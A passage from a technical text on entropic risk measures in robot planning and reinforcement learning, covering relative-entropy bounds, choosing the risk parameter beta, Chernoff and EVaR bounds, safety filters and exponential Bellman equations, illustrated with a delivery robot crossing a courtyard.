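Engineers can easily break this rule by accident, since they often normalise signals before training. Suppose someone records a collision as 1 instead of 100 but leaves beta at 0.01. The entropic risk of policy B becomes 0.1005, or 10.05 in the old units, so the agent is almost risk-neutral. For the same reason, beta = 1 may represent very different degrees of caution in two papers.

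### The relative-entropy form

The word "entropic" refers to another formula for the same quantity. Let P be the model's probability distribution over runs and Q an alternative distribution. The *relative entropy* of Q with respect to P, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is

KL(Q||P) = sum over runs x of Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)).

It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The *Donsker–Varadhan formula* is then

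rho_beta(C) = maximum over Q of { E_Q[C] − (1/beta) KL(Q||P) },

where E_Q is the average under Q. Moharrami and colleagues give a short proof for finite sets of outcomes. Define a tilted distribution Q*, which makes costly runs more likely:

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(beta C(x)) / E_P[exp(beta C)].

The logarithm of Q*(x)/P(x) is beta C(x) − log E_P[exp(beta C)]. Substituting this into the definition of KL(Q||Q*) gives

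KL(Q||Q*) = KL(Q||P) − beta E_Q[C] + log E_P[exp(beta C)].

Dividing by beta and rearranging,

rho_beta(C) = E_Q[C] − (1/beta) KL(Q||P) + (1/beta) KL(Q||Q*).

The last term is never negative, so the first two terms cannot exceed the entropic risk for any Q. It is zero when Q is the tilted distribution Q*, so Q* attains the maximum.

For policy B, an alternative distribution is just another probability q of an accident. With beta = 0.01, the formula multiplies the relative entropy by 100:

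| Accident probability q | Mean cost under Q | Relative-entropy charge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the model) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 1.22 | 13.78 |
| 0.232 (tilted) | 23.20 | 7.34 | 15.86 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 15.37 | 14.63 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 51.08 | −1.08 |

The tilted probability is 0.1 × 2.718/1.172, or about 0.232. A larger beta reduces the penalty on alternatives. At beta = 0.1 the tilted probability is 0.9996, so the measure evaluates policy B almost as if every run ended in a collision.

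*InFlow* (2026), a work on seasonal energy storage, describes the formula as a worst case with a penalty. This resembles Whittle's game against nature, except that the opponent chooses the probabilities of runs instead of the noise. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that a planner who guards against wrong transition probabilities, with a relative-entropy penalty, solves the same problem as one who trusts the model and has exponential risk preferences, so the computation doesn't need to include the opponent.

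### Protection against a wrong model

Since the formula is a maximum, every alternative Q satisfies

E_Q[C] ≤ rho_beta(C) + KL(Q||P)/beta.

Suppose the true accident probability of policy B is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the model is then 0.0444, so at beta = 0.01 the bound on the true mean is 15.86 + 4.44 = 20.30, slightly above the actual value of 20. An engineer who knows that the relative entropy is at most 0.0444 can bound the average cost without knowing where the model is wrong.

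Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, apply this reasoning to agents that train in a simulator and then work in a slightly different environment. Here, P is the distribution of whole trajectories in the simulator.

The relative entropy of a modelling error grows with the number of independent events the error affects. If a hundred robots follow policy B independently and the crowd is twice as dangerous as the model predicts, the relative entropy for the fleet is 4.44. Entropic risks of independent costs add up, so the bound for the fleet is 2,030, still 20.30 per robot. Föllmer and Knispel compare this with a measure that takes the worst mean within a fixed relative entropy c of the model. As the number n of independent positions grows, the amount per position by which that measure exceeds the mean shrinks like sigma × sqrt(2c/n),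 where sigma is the standard deviation of one position. With c = 0.0444, the worst mean is 20 for one robot and about 10.9 per robot for a hundred. The fixed limit is too small to include an error that all the robots share, so this measure would understate the risk if the whole fleet relied on the same faulty crowd model.

The inequality is also limited to bounding the average cost in the true environment, which can be much lower than the entropic risk there. With a true accident probability of 0.2, the entropic risk of policy B is 29.54, above the bound of 20.30. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) remarks that robustness for rare events and risk-sensitive quantities had received little attention, and uses a different divergence to treat them.

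A more serious gap is that the measure ignores events to which the model gives probability zero. If Q allows something that P rules out, KL(Q||P) is infinite and the bound gives no information. Policy A costs 10 in every modelled run, so its entropic risk is 10 at every beta. But if the gravel path actually floods in one run out of twenty and destroys a robot worth 1,000, the true mean is 59.5. Wrong costs cause the same problem. If a collision really costs 200 and the model only contains costs of 0 and 100, the opponent can't choose 200.

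In *Entropic Risk Measures on Wiener Space*, Föllmer (2026) considers the standard model of continuous random motion, in which a path's volatility is a known constant with probability one. Any alternative with finite relative entropy has the same volatility, so the entropic risk of a position that depends only on volatility is just its expected loss, however large beta is. A discrete version shows why. If normal noise has twice the variance that the model assumes, the relative entropy is about 0.153 per observation, or 153 over 1,000 steps, and the total grows without limit as observations become more frequent. To avoid this, Föllmer divides the relative entropy by the number of observations before taking the limit.

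The inequality can also fail to cover experiments on robustness. Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral agent's performance dropped substantially, and they report that risk-sensitive training made agents more robust. But in the standard version of this task, the cart and pole move deterministically after each push. A pole of another length leads to states that have probability zero under the training model, so the relative entropy is infinite. The inequality therefore does not explain the result, though the experiment does support the method as a practical tool.

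### Choosing beta

A common objection is that nobody knows their own beta. Holt and Laury observed in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) that risk aversion is fundamental to standard theories of insurance and investment, yet experiments had provided little guidance about it. For a robot, beta is more a design decision, like the limit d on expected cost, than a fact about someone's psychology. The designer still has to justify the choice, and can do so in several ways.

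One way to choose beta is to ask an operator about a tolerable gamble. An operator who would accept a sure loss of at most 15.86 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100 has a beta of 0.01. Beta is easier to calculate from a question about a change to the robot that reduces the loss by x in half of all runs and increases it by x/2 in the other half. A risk-averse operator accepts this change for small x and refuses it for large x. The operator is indifferent when the average of exp(−beta x) and exp(beta x/2) equals 1, which gives beta × x ≈ 0.962. An operator who is indifferent at x = 96 therefore has a beta of about 0.01.

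The stakes in the question should resemble the real ones. By the scaling rule, the operator who pays 15.86 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100 would have to pay 770 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 1,000, which few people would agree to. If the answers at different stakes imply different values of beta, exponential utility doesn't describe the operator's preferences over the whole range. In that case, the designer should give priority to the answers about serious accidents.

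A limit on the entropic risk implies a limit on the probability that the cost exceeds a given threshold, so an operator can also work backwards from the largest acceptable probability.

A third approach starts from a plausible model error. Föllmer and Knispel show that the worst mean within relative entropy c of the model is the minimum over beta of

rho_beta(C) + c/beta,

provided that c is small enough not to allow the worst outcome with certainty. The best beta is the one whose tilted distribution lies exactly at distance c. For a single possible accident with cost L, model probability p and highest plausible probability q, this is

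beta = (1/L) log[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ].

If the accident probability of policy B might be as high as 0.2, beta is 0.0081. An engineer can take this upper limit, q, from data. After 10 accidents in 100 test crossings, the upper limit of Wilson's 95% confidence interval is 0.174, which gives beta = 0.0064. After 100 accidents in 1,000 crossings, it is 0.120, which gives beta = 0.0021. *Data-driven nonlinear expectations for statistical uncertainty in decisions* (2016) develops a more general link, in which the penalty on an alternative model depends on how poorly it fits the observations. With enough data, this leads in some cases to the exponential certainty equivalent.

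A value of beta calibrated this way applies to only one cost distribution. Another policy might have the same mean cost as B but an accident costing 1,000 with probability 0.01. At beta = 0.0081, its tilted accident probability is 0.97, which would imply an implausibly large error in the estimate of 0.01. Keeping the relative entropy at 0.0444 would limit the tilted probability to 0.052, which corresponds to beta = 0.0017. The designer therefore has to check the tilted distribution of each policy under consideration.

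Calibrating beta by model error also addresses a different concern from calibrating it by gambles. Foellmer and Weber distinguish classical risk aversion, which comes from a concave utility function, from aversion to model risk, which comes from a convex risk measure, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*. The entropic formula gives the same number under both readings. But more data should reduce the operator's fear of a wrong model without making a known 10% chance of injury any more acceptable. An operator with both concerns therefore shouldn't let beta shrink to zero as the test crossings accumulate.

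A rough value of beta is often enough. In the earlier choice between the two gates, the ranking changes only once, at a beta of about 0.0034, so the robot takes the south gate whether beta is 0.0064, 0.0081 or 0.01.

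## From an entropic limit to a bound on the probability of harm

The Chernoff bound converts a limit on the entropic risk into a limit on the probability that the cost reaches any given threshold. Engineers have used it to approximate limits on probabilities and to build filters that correct a robot's actions before it carries them out.

### The Chernoff bound

Let b be a cost that the operator wants to avoid, such as the 100 of a collision. Consider the quantity exp(beta (C − b)). If C is at least b, the exponent is zero or more and the quantity is at least 1. If C is below b, the quantity is still positive. It is therefore never smaller than an indicator that equals 1 when C is at least b and 0 otherwise. The average of the indicator is the probability P(C ≥ b), so

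P(C ≥ b) ≤ E[exp(beta (C − b))] = exp(−beta b) E[exp(beta C)].

By the definition of the entropic risk, E[exp(beta C)] equals exp(beta rho_beta(C)). Hence

P(C ≥ b) ≤ exp(beta (rho_beta(C) − b)).

This holds for every positive beta, but it is informative only if the entropic risk is finite and below b.

For policy B, which cuts through the crowd, the true probability of a cost of 100 is 0.1. At beta = 0.01, its entropic risk is 15.86 and the bound on this probability is exp(−0.84), or about 0.43. At beta = 0.1, the entropic risk is 76.98 and the bound is about 0.10, very close to the true probability. For policy A, which always costs 10, the bound is 0.41 at beta = 0.01 and 0.0001 at beta = 0.1. The bound at beta = 0.01 therefore barely distinguishes policy B, which sometimes injures people, from policy A, which never does.

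An operator can also use the bound in reverse. To keep P(C ≥ b) at or below delta, it is enough to require

rho_beta(C) ≤ b − log(1/delta)/beta.

With b = 100 and delta = 0.01, the limit on the entropic risk is 53.9 at beta = 0.1 and 7.9 at beta = 0.05, which excludes even policy A. At beta = 0.01 the limit is −360, which no non-negative cost can meet. A strict limit on probability thus requires a fairly large beta.

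### How loose the bound can be

If the cost is normal with mean mu and standard deviation sigma, and b lies k standard deviations above the mean, the bound is exp(beta^2 sigma^2/2 − beta k sigma). It is lowest at beta = k/sigma, where it equals exp(−k^2/2). For k = 3 this is 0.011, about eight times the true probability of 0.00135. (Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance, gives 0.1.) The bound is looser at other values of beta. For k = 3, it is 0.082 at beta = 1/sigma, and from beta = 6/sigma upwards it is at least 1 and therefore uninformative.

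In general, the best beta is the one whose tilted distribution has mean b. For policy B and b = 100, no tilted distribution reaches that mean, so the bound keeps improving as beta grows. With b = 50, the best beta is 0.022, which raises the tilted accident probability to 0.5. The bound is then 0.6, although the true probability is still 0.1. Markov's inequality, which divides the mean of a non-negative cost by the threshold, gives 0.2 here.

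The Chernoff bound is much tighter when harm builds up from many independent events. Suppose the robot makes 100 independent crossings, each with a 10% chance of an accident. The probability of 20 or more accidents is about 0.002. The best Chernoff bound is 0.012, while Markov's inequality gives 0.5. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) similarly expect the bound to be tighter in MDPs with rich reward signals and for distributions with light tails.

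All these probabilities come from the model. If the model is wrong, the Chernoff bound may fail, but Noorani and colleagues combine Markov's inequality with the relative-entropy bound on the true mean. In terms of a non-negative cost, their result is

P_Q(C ≥ b) ≤ (rho_beta(C) + KL(Q||P)/beta)/b,

where Q is the true distribution and P the model. If the true accident probability of policy B is 0.2 instead of 0.1, this gives 0.203 at beta = 0.01 and b = 100. The price of this protection is that the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/b, instead of exponentially.

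### Entropic value at risk

An operator may prefer to fix an acceptable probability alpha and ask which cost the robot will exceed no more often than that. Setting the Chernoff bound equal to alpha and solving for b gives rho_beta(C) + log(1/alpha)/beta. Every beta gives a valid answer, so the operator can take the lowest:

EVaR_alpha(C) = minimum over beta > 0 of { rho_beta(C) + log(1/alpha)/beta }.

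(If no beta attains the minimum, the formula uses the limiting value.) Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced this quantity, the *entropic value at risk*, in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). It is the tightest upper bound that the Chernoff inequality can give on two older measures. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most alpha. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. For policy B, the three measures are:

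| alpha | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 57.7 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 86.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The formula for EVaR has the same form as Föllmer and Knispel's formula for the worst mean within relative entropy c of the model, with c = log(1/alpha). EVaR is therefore the worst mean over a fixed set of alternative models, and alpha determines the size of the set. At alpha = 0.2, the permitted relative entropy is 1.61, which is enough to raise policy B's accident probability from 0.1 to 0.865.

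Because the formula optimizes beta separately for each cost, changing the units of cost only rescales the EVaR. For example, doubling all costs halves the best beta and doubles the EVaR. The EVaR is therefore coherent, unlike the entropic risk at a fixed beta.

For a normal cost, EVaR is mu + sigma × sqrt(2 log(1/alpha)), as Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017) state in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*. At alpha = 0.05, this is 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 for CVaR and 1.64 for VaR. They also point out that EVaR responds to losses of every size, whereas CVaR ignores changes to losses below the VaR. In their sample-based portfolio problems, the number of variables and constraints grows with the sample size under CVaR but not under EVaR. Computing times were generally similar, and EVaR had the advantage in larger samples. Explicit formulas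 for EVaR were long available only for normal costs, but *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* adds formulas for several other distributions, including the Poisson, gamma and Laplace.

Marthe and colleagues apply the same idea to MDPs. A policy that minimises the probability of a low return usually has to track the reward so far, which enlarges the state and increases the computation needed for planning. They instead minimise the Chernoff bound over both beta and the policy. The resulting policy is also optimal for the entropic objective at some beta, and it depends only on the current state and the time step. It may not minimise the true probability of a low return, because a policy with a smaller Chernoff bound can still produce low returns more often.

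### Approximating chance constraints

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a requirement fails. If a designer chooses x, and F(x) is a random quantity that is positive when the requirement fails, the constraint is P(F(x) > 0) ≤ alpha. According to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of tail-risk measures, keeping the EVaR of F(x) at or below zero is enough to satisfy the constraint.

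Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, give reasons to accept this stricter condition. If alpha is small, checking the original constraint by simulation takes very many samples. The set of admissible designs may also be non-convex, which makes the best one hard to find. Even for a weighted sum of uniformly distributed variables, no efficient algorithm can compute the failure probability accurately unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

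Their remedy is to replace the indicator of failure with a convex function that is never smaller. With an exponential function, the constraint becomes

minimum over t > 0 of { t log E[exp(F(x)/t)] + t log(1/alpha) } ≤ 0.

Substituting t = 1/beta turns the left side into EVaR_alpha(F(x)). Nemirovski and Shapiro call this the *Bernstein approximation*. János Pintér had earlier proposed a version in which the user fixes the scale t in advance. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that, under suitable assumptions about F, the expression in braces is jointly convex in x and t, so a solver can find the best design and the best beta at the same time.

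The function max(1 + z, 0) gives a tighter approximation than the exponential and leads to a limit on CVaR. But when F is a sum of independent terms, the logarithm of the average of its exponential is also a sum, so each term can be computed separately. No similar shortcut is known for CVaR.

Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the Bernstein approximation on a made-up investment problem with 64 risky assets and one safe one. The goal was to choose a portfolio that maximized the profit level it would reach with probability at least 0.95. The approximation gave a profit level of 0.0586, which the portfolio missed in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, about 1/25 of the allowed rate. When they raised the nominal risk in the approximation from 0.05 to 0.3, the profit level rose to 0.0689 and the miss rate to 4.3%, still within the 5% limit. An upper bound on the best achievable profit level was 0.0799.

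The main alternative was to draw random scenarios and require the portfolio to meet its target in all of them. With 14,684 scenarios, the number that theory recommends, this gave 0.0557. The experiment shows that an exponential limit can leave much of the permitted risk unused, and that tuning the limit by simulation can recover some of it. But such tuning works only if failures occur often enough in simulation to be counted, so for very small alpha the designer has to rely on the untuned bound.

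### A filter for proposed actions

The Chernoff bound can also apply to a single step of a robot's behaviour. Lederer and colleagues use it in their 2023 work on inhibitory control to build a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action a policy proposes and changes it if necessary. The original policy selects actions to gain reward, while the filter handles safety.

The designer first divides the states into safe and unsafe ones and chooses a non-negative cost c that is at least c_hat in every unsafe state. A separate backup policy tries only to keep this cost low. Its value function is

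V(x) = E[c(x_0) + gamma c(x_1) + gamma^2 c(x_2) + ...],

where x_0 = x is the starting state and gamma is a discount factor. Since no term is negative, V is at least c_hat in every unsafe state. Any level xi_bar below c_hat therefore marks out a region, V(x) ≤ xi_bar, that contains no unsafe states. A higher level may also work, and the authors suggest searching for it numerically.

At each step, the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

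rho_beta(V(x')) ≤ xi,

where x' is the next state and xi is below xi_bar. The next state is random for two reasons: the environment is noisy, and the engineer has only a probability distribution over possible models of the robot. The entropic measure covers both. It doesn't apply to the costs after the next step, because V is an ordinary expected value.

Applying the Chernoff bound to V(x') with the threshold xi_bar gives

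P(V(x') > xi_bar) ≤ exp(beta (xi − xi_bar)).

The gap between the two levels, xi_bar − xi, acts as a safety margin. If beta times this gap is 4.6, for example, the probability of leaving the region in one step is at most 0.01.

Lederer and colleagues also give conditions under which standard reinforcement learning finds a suitable backup policy. The main one is that some policy can reduce the cost quickly enough to keep V(x) below theta × c(x) plus a constant, where theta is less than 1/(1 − gamma). If the constant is zero, the optimal backup policy satisfies

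E[V(x')] ≤ (1/gamma)(1 − 1/theta) V(x).

With gamma = 0.9 and theta = 5, the factor in front of V(x) is 0.89, so a robot at the boundary moves back inside on average. By the small-beta argument, some positive beta therefore also keeps the entropic risk below xi_bar. But the failure bound at that beta may be close to 1.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper states its guarantee for the smaller region, V(x) ≤ xi, but the proof bounds the probability of leaving the larger one, V(x) ≤ xi_bar. The guarantee can fail as stated. For example, if xi = 10, xi_bar = 20 and beta = 0.1, and V(x') is 10.2 with probability 0.9 and 6 otherwise, the entropic risk is 9.85, which meets the limit of 10. The robot still leaves the smaller region with probability 0.9, above the stated maximum of exp(−1), or 0.37, although it never leaves the larger region. Stating the result for the larger region, which also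 contains no unsafe states, corrects the error. The entropic condition must then hold throughout that region, as the paper's proposition already assumes.

A small probability of failure at each step can add up to a large one over a whole run. If the robot stays in the region with probability at least 1 − delta at each step, Lederer and colleagues give (1 − delta)^K as a lower bound on the probability that it stays there for K steps. With delta = 0.01 and K = 100, this is about 0.37. Guaranteeing 0.99 over 100 steps requires a delta of about 0.0001. Because delta falls exponentially as beta × (xi_bar − xi) grows, this only requires doubling that product, from 4.6 to 9.2. The actual probability of staying inside may be much higher than the bound, since the robot may not be near the boundary at every step.

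The multiplication is valid for noise that is independent at each step, but not in general for a fixed, unknown property of the robot. Suppose the robot has one of 100 equally likely hidden defects, and its first step takes it to a place where only that defect causes a failure. In each place, one defect in 100 is dangerous, so the model gives a one-step failure probability of 0.01 everywhere, yet the robot always fails on its second step. A valid guarantee for the whole run must account for what the robot's position reveals about the defect.

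### Why a large beta can leave no admissible action

For a fixed xi and xi_bar, raising beta lowers the bound on the failure probability. It also raises the entropic risk of each action whose outcome is uncertain, and so makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose that under the safest available action, V(x') is roughly normal with mean 16 and standard deviation 2. Its entropic risk is then 16 + 2 beta. With xi_bar = 20, the lowest xi that this action can meet, and the resulting bound, are:

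| beta | Lowest feasible xi | Bound on leaving the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 |

If the designer fixes xi at 18, no action is admissible once beta exceeds 1. From beta = 2 onwards, no action is admissible for any xi below xi_bar, even though the true probability of leaving the region under the safest action is only 0.023. Lederer and colleagues compare this with the neurotic breakdown of exponential control, but here the entropic risk remains finite and no action can bring it below the limit. The designer then needs a rule for what the robot should do when the filter finds no solution.

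### The Half-Cheetah simulation

Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated robot with six powered joints that runs in a vertical plane. The usual reward favours high speed and low effort. They set a speed limit of 2, which put safety in conflict with this reward. The robot's body mass varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The safety cost was the speed plus 10, so the backup policy learned to run backwards.

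At each step, the filter estimated the entropic risk from 100 sampled environments. The researchers simulated 100 steps for each of various combinations of beta and xi and averaged the results over three random seeds. Raising beta reduced both the number of speed violations and the average reward, and raising xi increased both. With a high xi and a low beta, the filtered robot broke the speed limit about as often as the unfiltered one but earned considerably less reward. The researchers infer that the filtered robot exceeded the limit by a smaller margin.

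The tradeoff between violations and reward went in the expected direction, though the experiment used only three seeds. But the simulation did not test the probability guarantee. The guarantee assumes that every chosen action satisfies the entropic condition, while the simulated filter only subtracted a fixed-weight penalty when an action violated it. The filter could therefore accept a dangerous action if the alternative was too far from the proposed one. The penalty was meant to let the robot recover after a violation. The estimated risk can also be too low when the danger is rare, because a sample of 100 environments has about a 37% chance of missing an event with probability 0.01.

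### Entropic barrier functions

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, connect the filter to control barrier functions, a common tool in robotics. A barrier function h is zero or positive only in safe states, and the controller tries to keep it from becoming negative. They set h(x) = xi_bar − V(x), so that h measures how far the robot is inside the region. The usual condition for noisy systems requires the expected value of h at the next state to be at least a h(x) + epsilon, with a between 0 and 1. The entropic version is

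−(1/beta) log E[exp(−beta h(x'))] ≥ a h(x) + epsilon.

In terms of V, this condition is rho_beta(V(x')) ≤ xi_bar − a h(x) − epsilon. After an allowance for risk, the robot must keep at least a fraction a of its current distance from the boundary, plus a fixed margin epsilon.

The paper's bound on the probability of staying safe for K steps from x_0 is

(1 − exp(−beta (a h(x_0) + epsilon))) × (1 − exp(−beta epsilon))^(K − 1).

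The first factor uses the known starting point. The second covers later steps, when the robot might be right on the boundary and epsilon is the only margin left. If epsilon is zero, the second factor is zero for runs of more than one step (K > 1), so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

The 2025 filter also works for several robots that know each other's positions but must choose their actions separately. Each robot first looks for an action that satisfies the condition whatever the others do. If any robot takes such an action, the whole group satisfies the condition. A robot that finds none instead stays close enough to a known safe policy to use at most an equal share of the available margin. This is always possible if the safe policy itself meets a stricter version of the condition.

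In one simulation, two controlled robots had to pull a passive mass towards position 1.75 without letting anything pass position 2. The original controller often overshot. With beta = 1, the filter slowed the robots and mostly prevented violations. Its results were close to those of a filter that chose both robots' actions centrally. In another simulation, two to four robots had to move towards the same point while staying at least 0.2 apart. Averaged over ten runs, violations fell as beta rose for every group size. The tracking error barely changed for two or three robots but increased for four.

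These results support using beta to control caution in practice, but they don't test the multi-step guarantee, because the experiments set epsilon to zero. The experiments also used only five samples to estimate each entropic risk. The estimate can't exceed the worst of the five values, however large beta is, and an event with probability 0.1 will be missing from all five samples about 59% of the time.

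## Planning with an entropic objective when the model is known

The safety filters described above correct one action at a time. A planner that knows the costs and transition probabilities of an MDP can instead find a policy that minimises the entropic risk of the total cost. Without discounting, this is almost as easy as minimising the expected cost, because the exponential of a sum of costs is a product of exponentials.

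### The exponential Bellman equation

Let c be the cost of the current step and C' the total cost of all later steps. Then

exp(beta (c + C')) = exp(beta c) exp(beta C').

Write W_t(x) for the lowest achievable average of exp(beta × remaining cost) from state x at step t. At the end of the run no cost remains, so W is 1. At earlier steps,

W_t(x) = minimum over actions a of { exp(beta c(x, a)) × sum over x' of p(x'|x, a) W_{t+1}(x') },

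where p(x'|x, a) is the probability of moving to state x'. This is the *exponential Bellman equation*. (If the cost of an action depends on chance, its exponential goes inside the sum.) Taking logarithms and dividing by beta gives

V_t(x) = minimum over a of { c(x, a) + rho_beta(V_{t+1}(x')) },

where V_t(x) is the lowest entropic risk of the remaining cost. The ordinary Bellman equation has the expected value in place of rho_beta. In both cases the planner starts at the last step and works backwards.

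Suppose the delivery robot must cross a courtyard that is either quiet or busy. The gravel path round the edge costs 12. Cutting through the middle costs 100 if there is an accident, which has probability 0.05 in a quiet courtyard and 0.1 in a busy one, and nothing otherwise. Before crossing, the robot can go at once and find the courtyard quiet or busy with equal probability, or pay 2 to wait until it is quiet. With beta = 0.01, the calculation is:

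| Decision | Option | Average exponential | Entropic risk | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet courtyard | Gravel | 1.1275 | 12 | 12 |
| Quiet courtyard | Cut through | 1.0859 | 8.24 | 5 |
| Busy courtyard | Gravel | 1.1275 | 12 | 12 |
| Busy courtyard | Cut through | 1.1718 | 15.86 | 10 |
| Before crossing | Go at once | 1.1067 | 10.14 | 7.5 |
| Before crossing | Wait | 1.1079 | 10.24 | 7 |

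The figures for the first decision assume that the robot then makes the best crossing under each criterion. For example, the average exponential for going at once is half of 1.0859 plus half of 1.1275. The risk-averse robot goes at once and takes the gravel path if the courtyard is busy. A robot that minimises the mean cost would wait, because it would cut through the courtyard even if it were busy and so gains more from finding it quiet.

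### Time consistency

Suppose the robot reaches state x after accumulating a cost of k. The average of exp(beta × total cost) is then exp(beta k) times the average of exp(beta × remaining cost). Since exp(beta k) is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action is best. Over a finite number of steps, the best Markov policy is therefore as good as any history-dependent one, provided it can use a different rule at each step. Randomising doesn't help either, because it only averages the values of the available actions, and an average is never below the smallest value.

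Under a CVaR objective, by contrast, the best action can depend on costs already incurred. Suppose the robot has crossed one busy courtyard, with a 10% chance of an accident costing 100, and must cross another. The planner minimizes the CVaR of the total cost over the worst 20% of runs. If the robot has had an accident, the run is among the worst 20% whatever happens next, so only the mean cost of the second crossing matters. Cutting through is then better, with a mean cost of 10 compared with 12 for the gravel path. If the robot has had no accident, the gravel path is better. This policy has a CVaR of 61, compared with 62 for the best policy that ignores the outcome of the first crossing.

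The CVaR plan is also not *time-consistent*, meaning that the robot would abandon it partway through if it reconsidered. After an accident, a robot that applied the same CVaR criterion to the second crossing alone would choose the gravel path, which has a CVaR of 12, over cutting through, which has a CVaR of 50. Under the undiscounted entropic objective, the plan made at the start remains optimal at every later step.

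The property behind this is the *tower property*. For any information Y that arrives during the run,

rho_beta(C) = rho_beta(rho_beta(C | Y)),

so a planner can calculate the risk given Y first and then the risk of the result. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, cite a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, the entropic family, including its limits the mean and the worst case, is the only one with this property.

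### What discounting does

With a discount factor gamma, the planner has to take gamma outside the risk measure. The entropic measure lacks positive homogeneity, so this changes the risk parameter:

rho_beta(c + gamma X) = c + (1/beta) log E[exp(beta gamma X)] = c + gamma rho_{beta gamma}(X).

One step ahead the effective parameter is beta × gamma, and t steps ahead it is beta × gamma^t. Hau and colleagues build this into the value function. In terms of costs, their equation is

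V_t(x) = minimum over a of rho_{beta gamma^t}(c(x, a) + gamma V_{t+1}(x')).

The optimal policy is still Markov and deterministic, but the action it chooses in a given state can depend on the time step. *RASR* (2022) notes that this time dependence can remain even with an infinite horizon, where an ordinary discounted MDP has a *stationary* optimal policy, one that uses the same rule at every step.

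Discounting can make the optimal policy less cautious over time, even when the danger to pedestrians stays the same. Suppose the robot must cross a busy courtyard at every step, with beta = 0.01 and gamma = 0.9. Cutting through the crowd has a lower entropic risk than taking the gravel path, which has a cost of 12, when the effective risk parameter is below about 0.004. This parameter is 0.0043 at the ninth crossing and 0.0039 at the tenth, so the optimal policy takes the gravel path nine times and cuts through the crowd on every later crossing. The switch occurs because discounting shrinks the losses from later injuries, and the exponential objective penalizes risk less when losses are small. If the robot planned afresh with beta = 0.01 before the tenth crossing, it would choose the gravel path again. Discounting therefore reintroduces a form of time inconsistency unless the robot tracks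 how far its risk parameter has fallen.

The shrinking parameter makes it easier to compute a policy for an endless run. By Hoeffding's lemma, the entropic risk of a cost with range R exceeds its mean by at most beta R^2/8. In the courtyard example, the discounted cost from any crossing onward has a range of at most 1,000. Switching after 50 crossings to the policy with the lowest mean cost therefore adds at most 0.01 × 0.9^100 × 1,000^2/8, or about 0.03, to the entropic risk of the run. Hau and colleagues show that a planner can get within delta of the optimum in time proportional to S^2 A log(1/delta), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

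### Total cost without discounting

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, drop the discount, so the effective risk parameter stays constant at beta. They assume instead that the MDP is *transient*, meaning that the expected number of steps before the run ends is finite under every stationary policy. They prove that if the optimal entropic value is finite, some stationary deterministic policy attains it. Unlike earlier results, theirs do not require all rewards to have the same sign.

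For a fixed stationary policy, the expected values of exp(beta × total cost) from each starting state form a vector w that satisfies the linear equation w = Bw + b. Each entry of the matrix B is the probability of moving between two states multiplied by exp(beta × cost) for that move, and b contains the corresponding terms for moves that end the run. The expected values are finite only if the largest eigenvalue of B is below 1 in absolute value. This condition can fail even in a transient MDP, because the exponential may grow faster with the length of a run than the probability of a long run shrinks.

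Su and colleagues illustrate this with a single state where each step costs 0.2 and the run continues with probability 0.9, so the mean total cost is 2. The entropic risk is 2.68 at beta = 0.25 and 6.06 at beta = 0.5, and it is infinite once 0.9 × exp(0.2 beta) reaches 1, at a beta of about 0.53. Replacing the chance of stopping with a discount factor of 0.9 makes the total cost exactly 2 in every run, so the entropic risk is 2 for every beta. The two models are interchangeable in ordinary reinforcement learning, but under an entropic objective the discounted model leaves out the risk that a costly run will last a long time.

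For the measures already introduced, Su and colleagues give the following types of optimal policy:

| Criterion | Discounted | Undiscounted, transient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | stationary | stationary |
| Entropic risk | Markov, time-dependent | stationary |
| EVaR | Markov, time-dependent | stationary |
| VaR and CVaR | history-dependent | history-dependent |

They adapt value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming to the problem. Policy iteration needs a starting policy with a finite value, and they have no practical way to find one. The transience assumption also excludes some ordinary designs, such as one where the robot can stay parked forever, because then not every policy ends the run.

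Their test problem is a gambling game in which each bet wins with probability 0.68. The player can quit at any time and keep the current capital. The game also ends when the capital reaches 7 or zero, and zero is scored as −1. They optimised EVaR by solving a series of entropic problems. At alpha = 0.2, the most cautious setting shown, the player always quits immediately. At 0.4, the player bets 1 unit at a time and quits if the capital falls to 1. At 0.9, the player makes larger bets, and the 7,000 simulated games ended with either 7 or −1. The example is tiny, but it shows that a stationary policy is easy to inspect.

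### The recursive alternative

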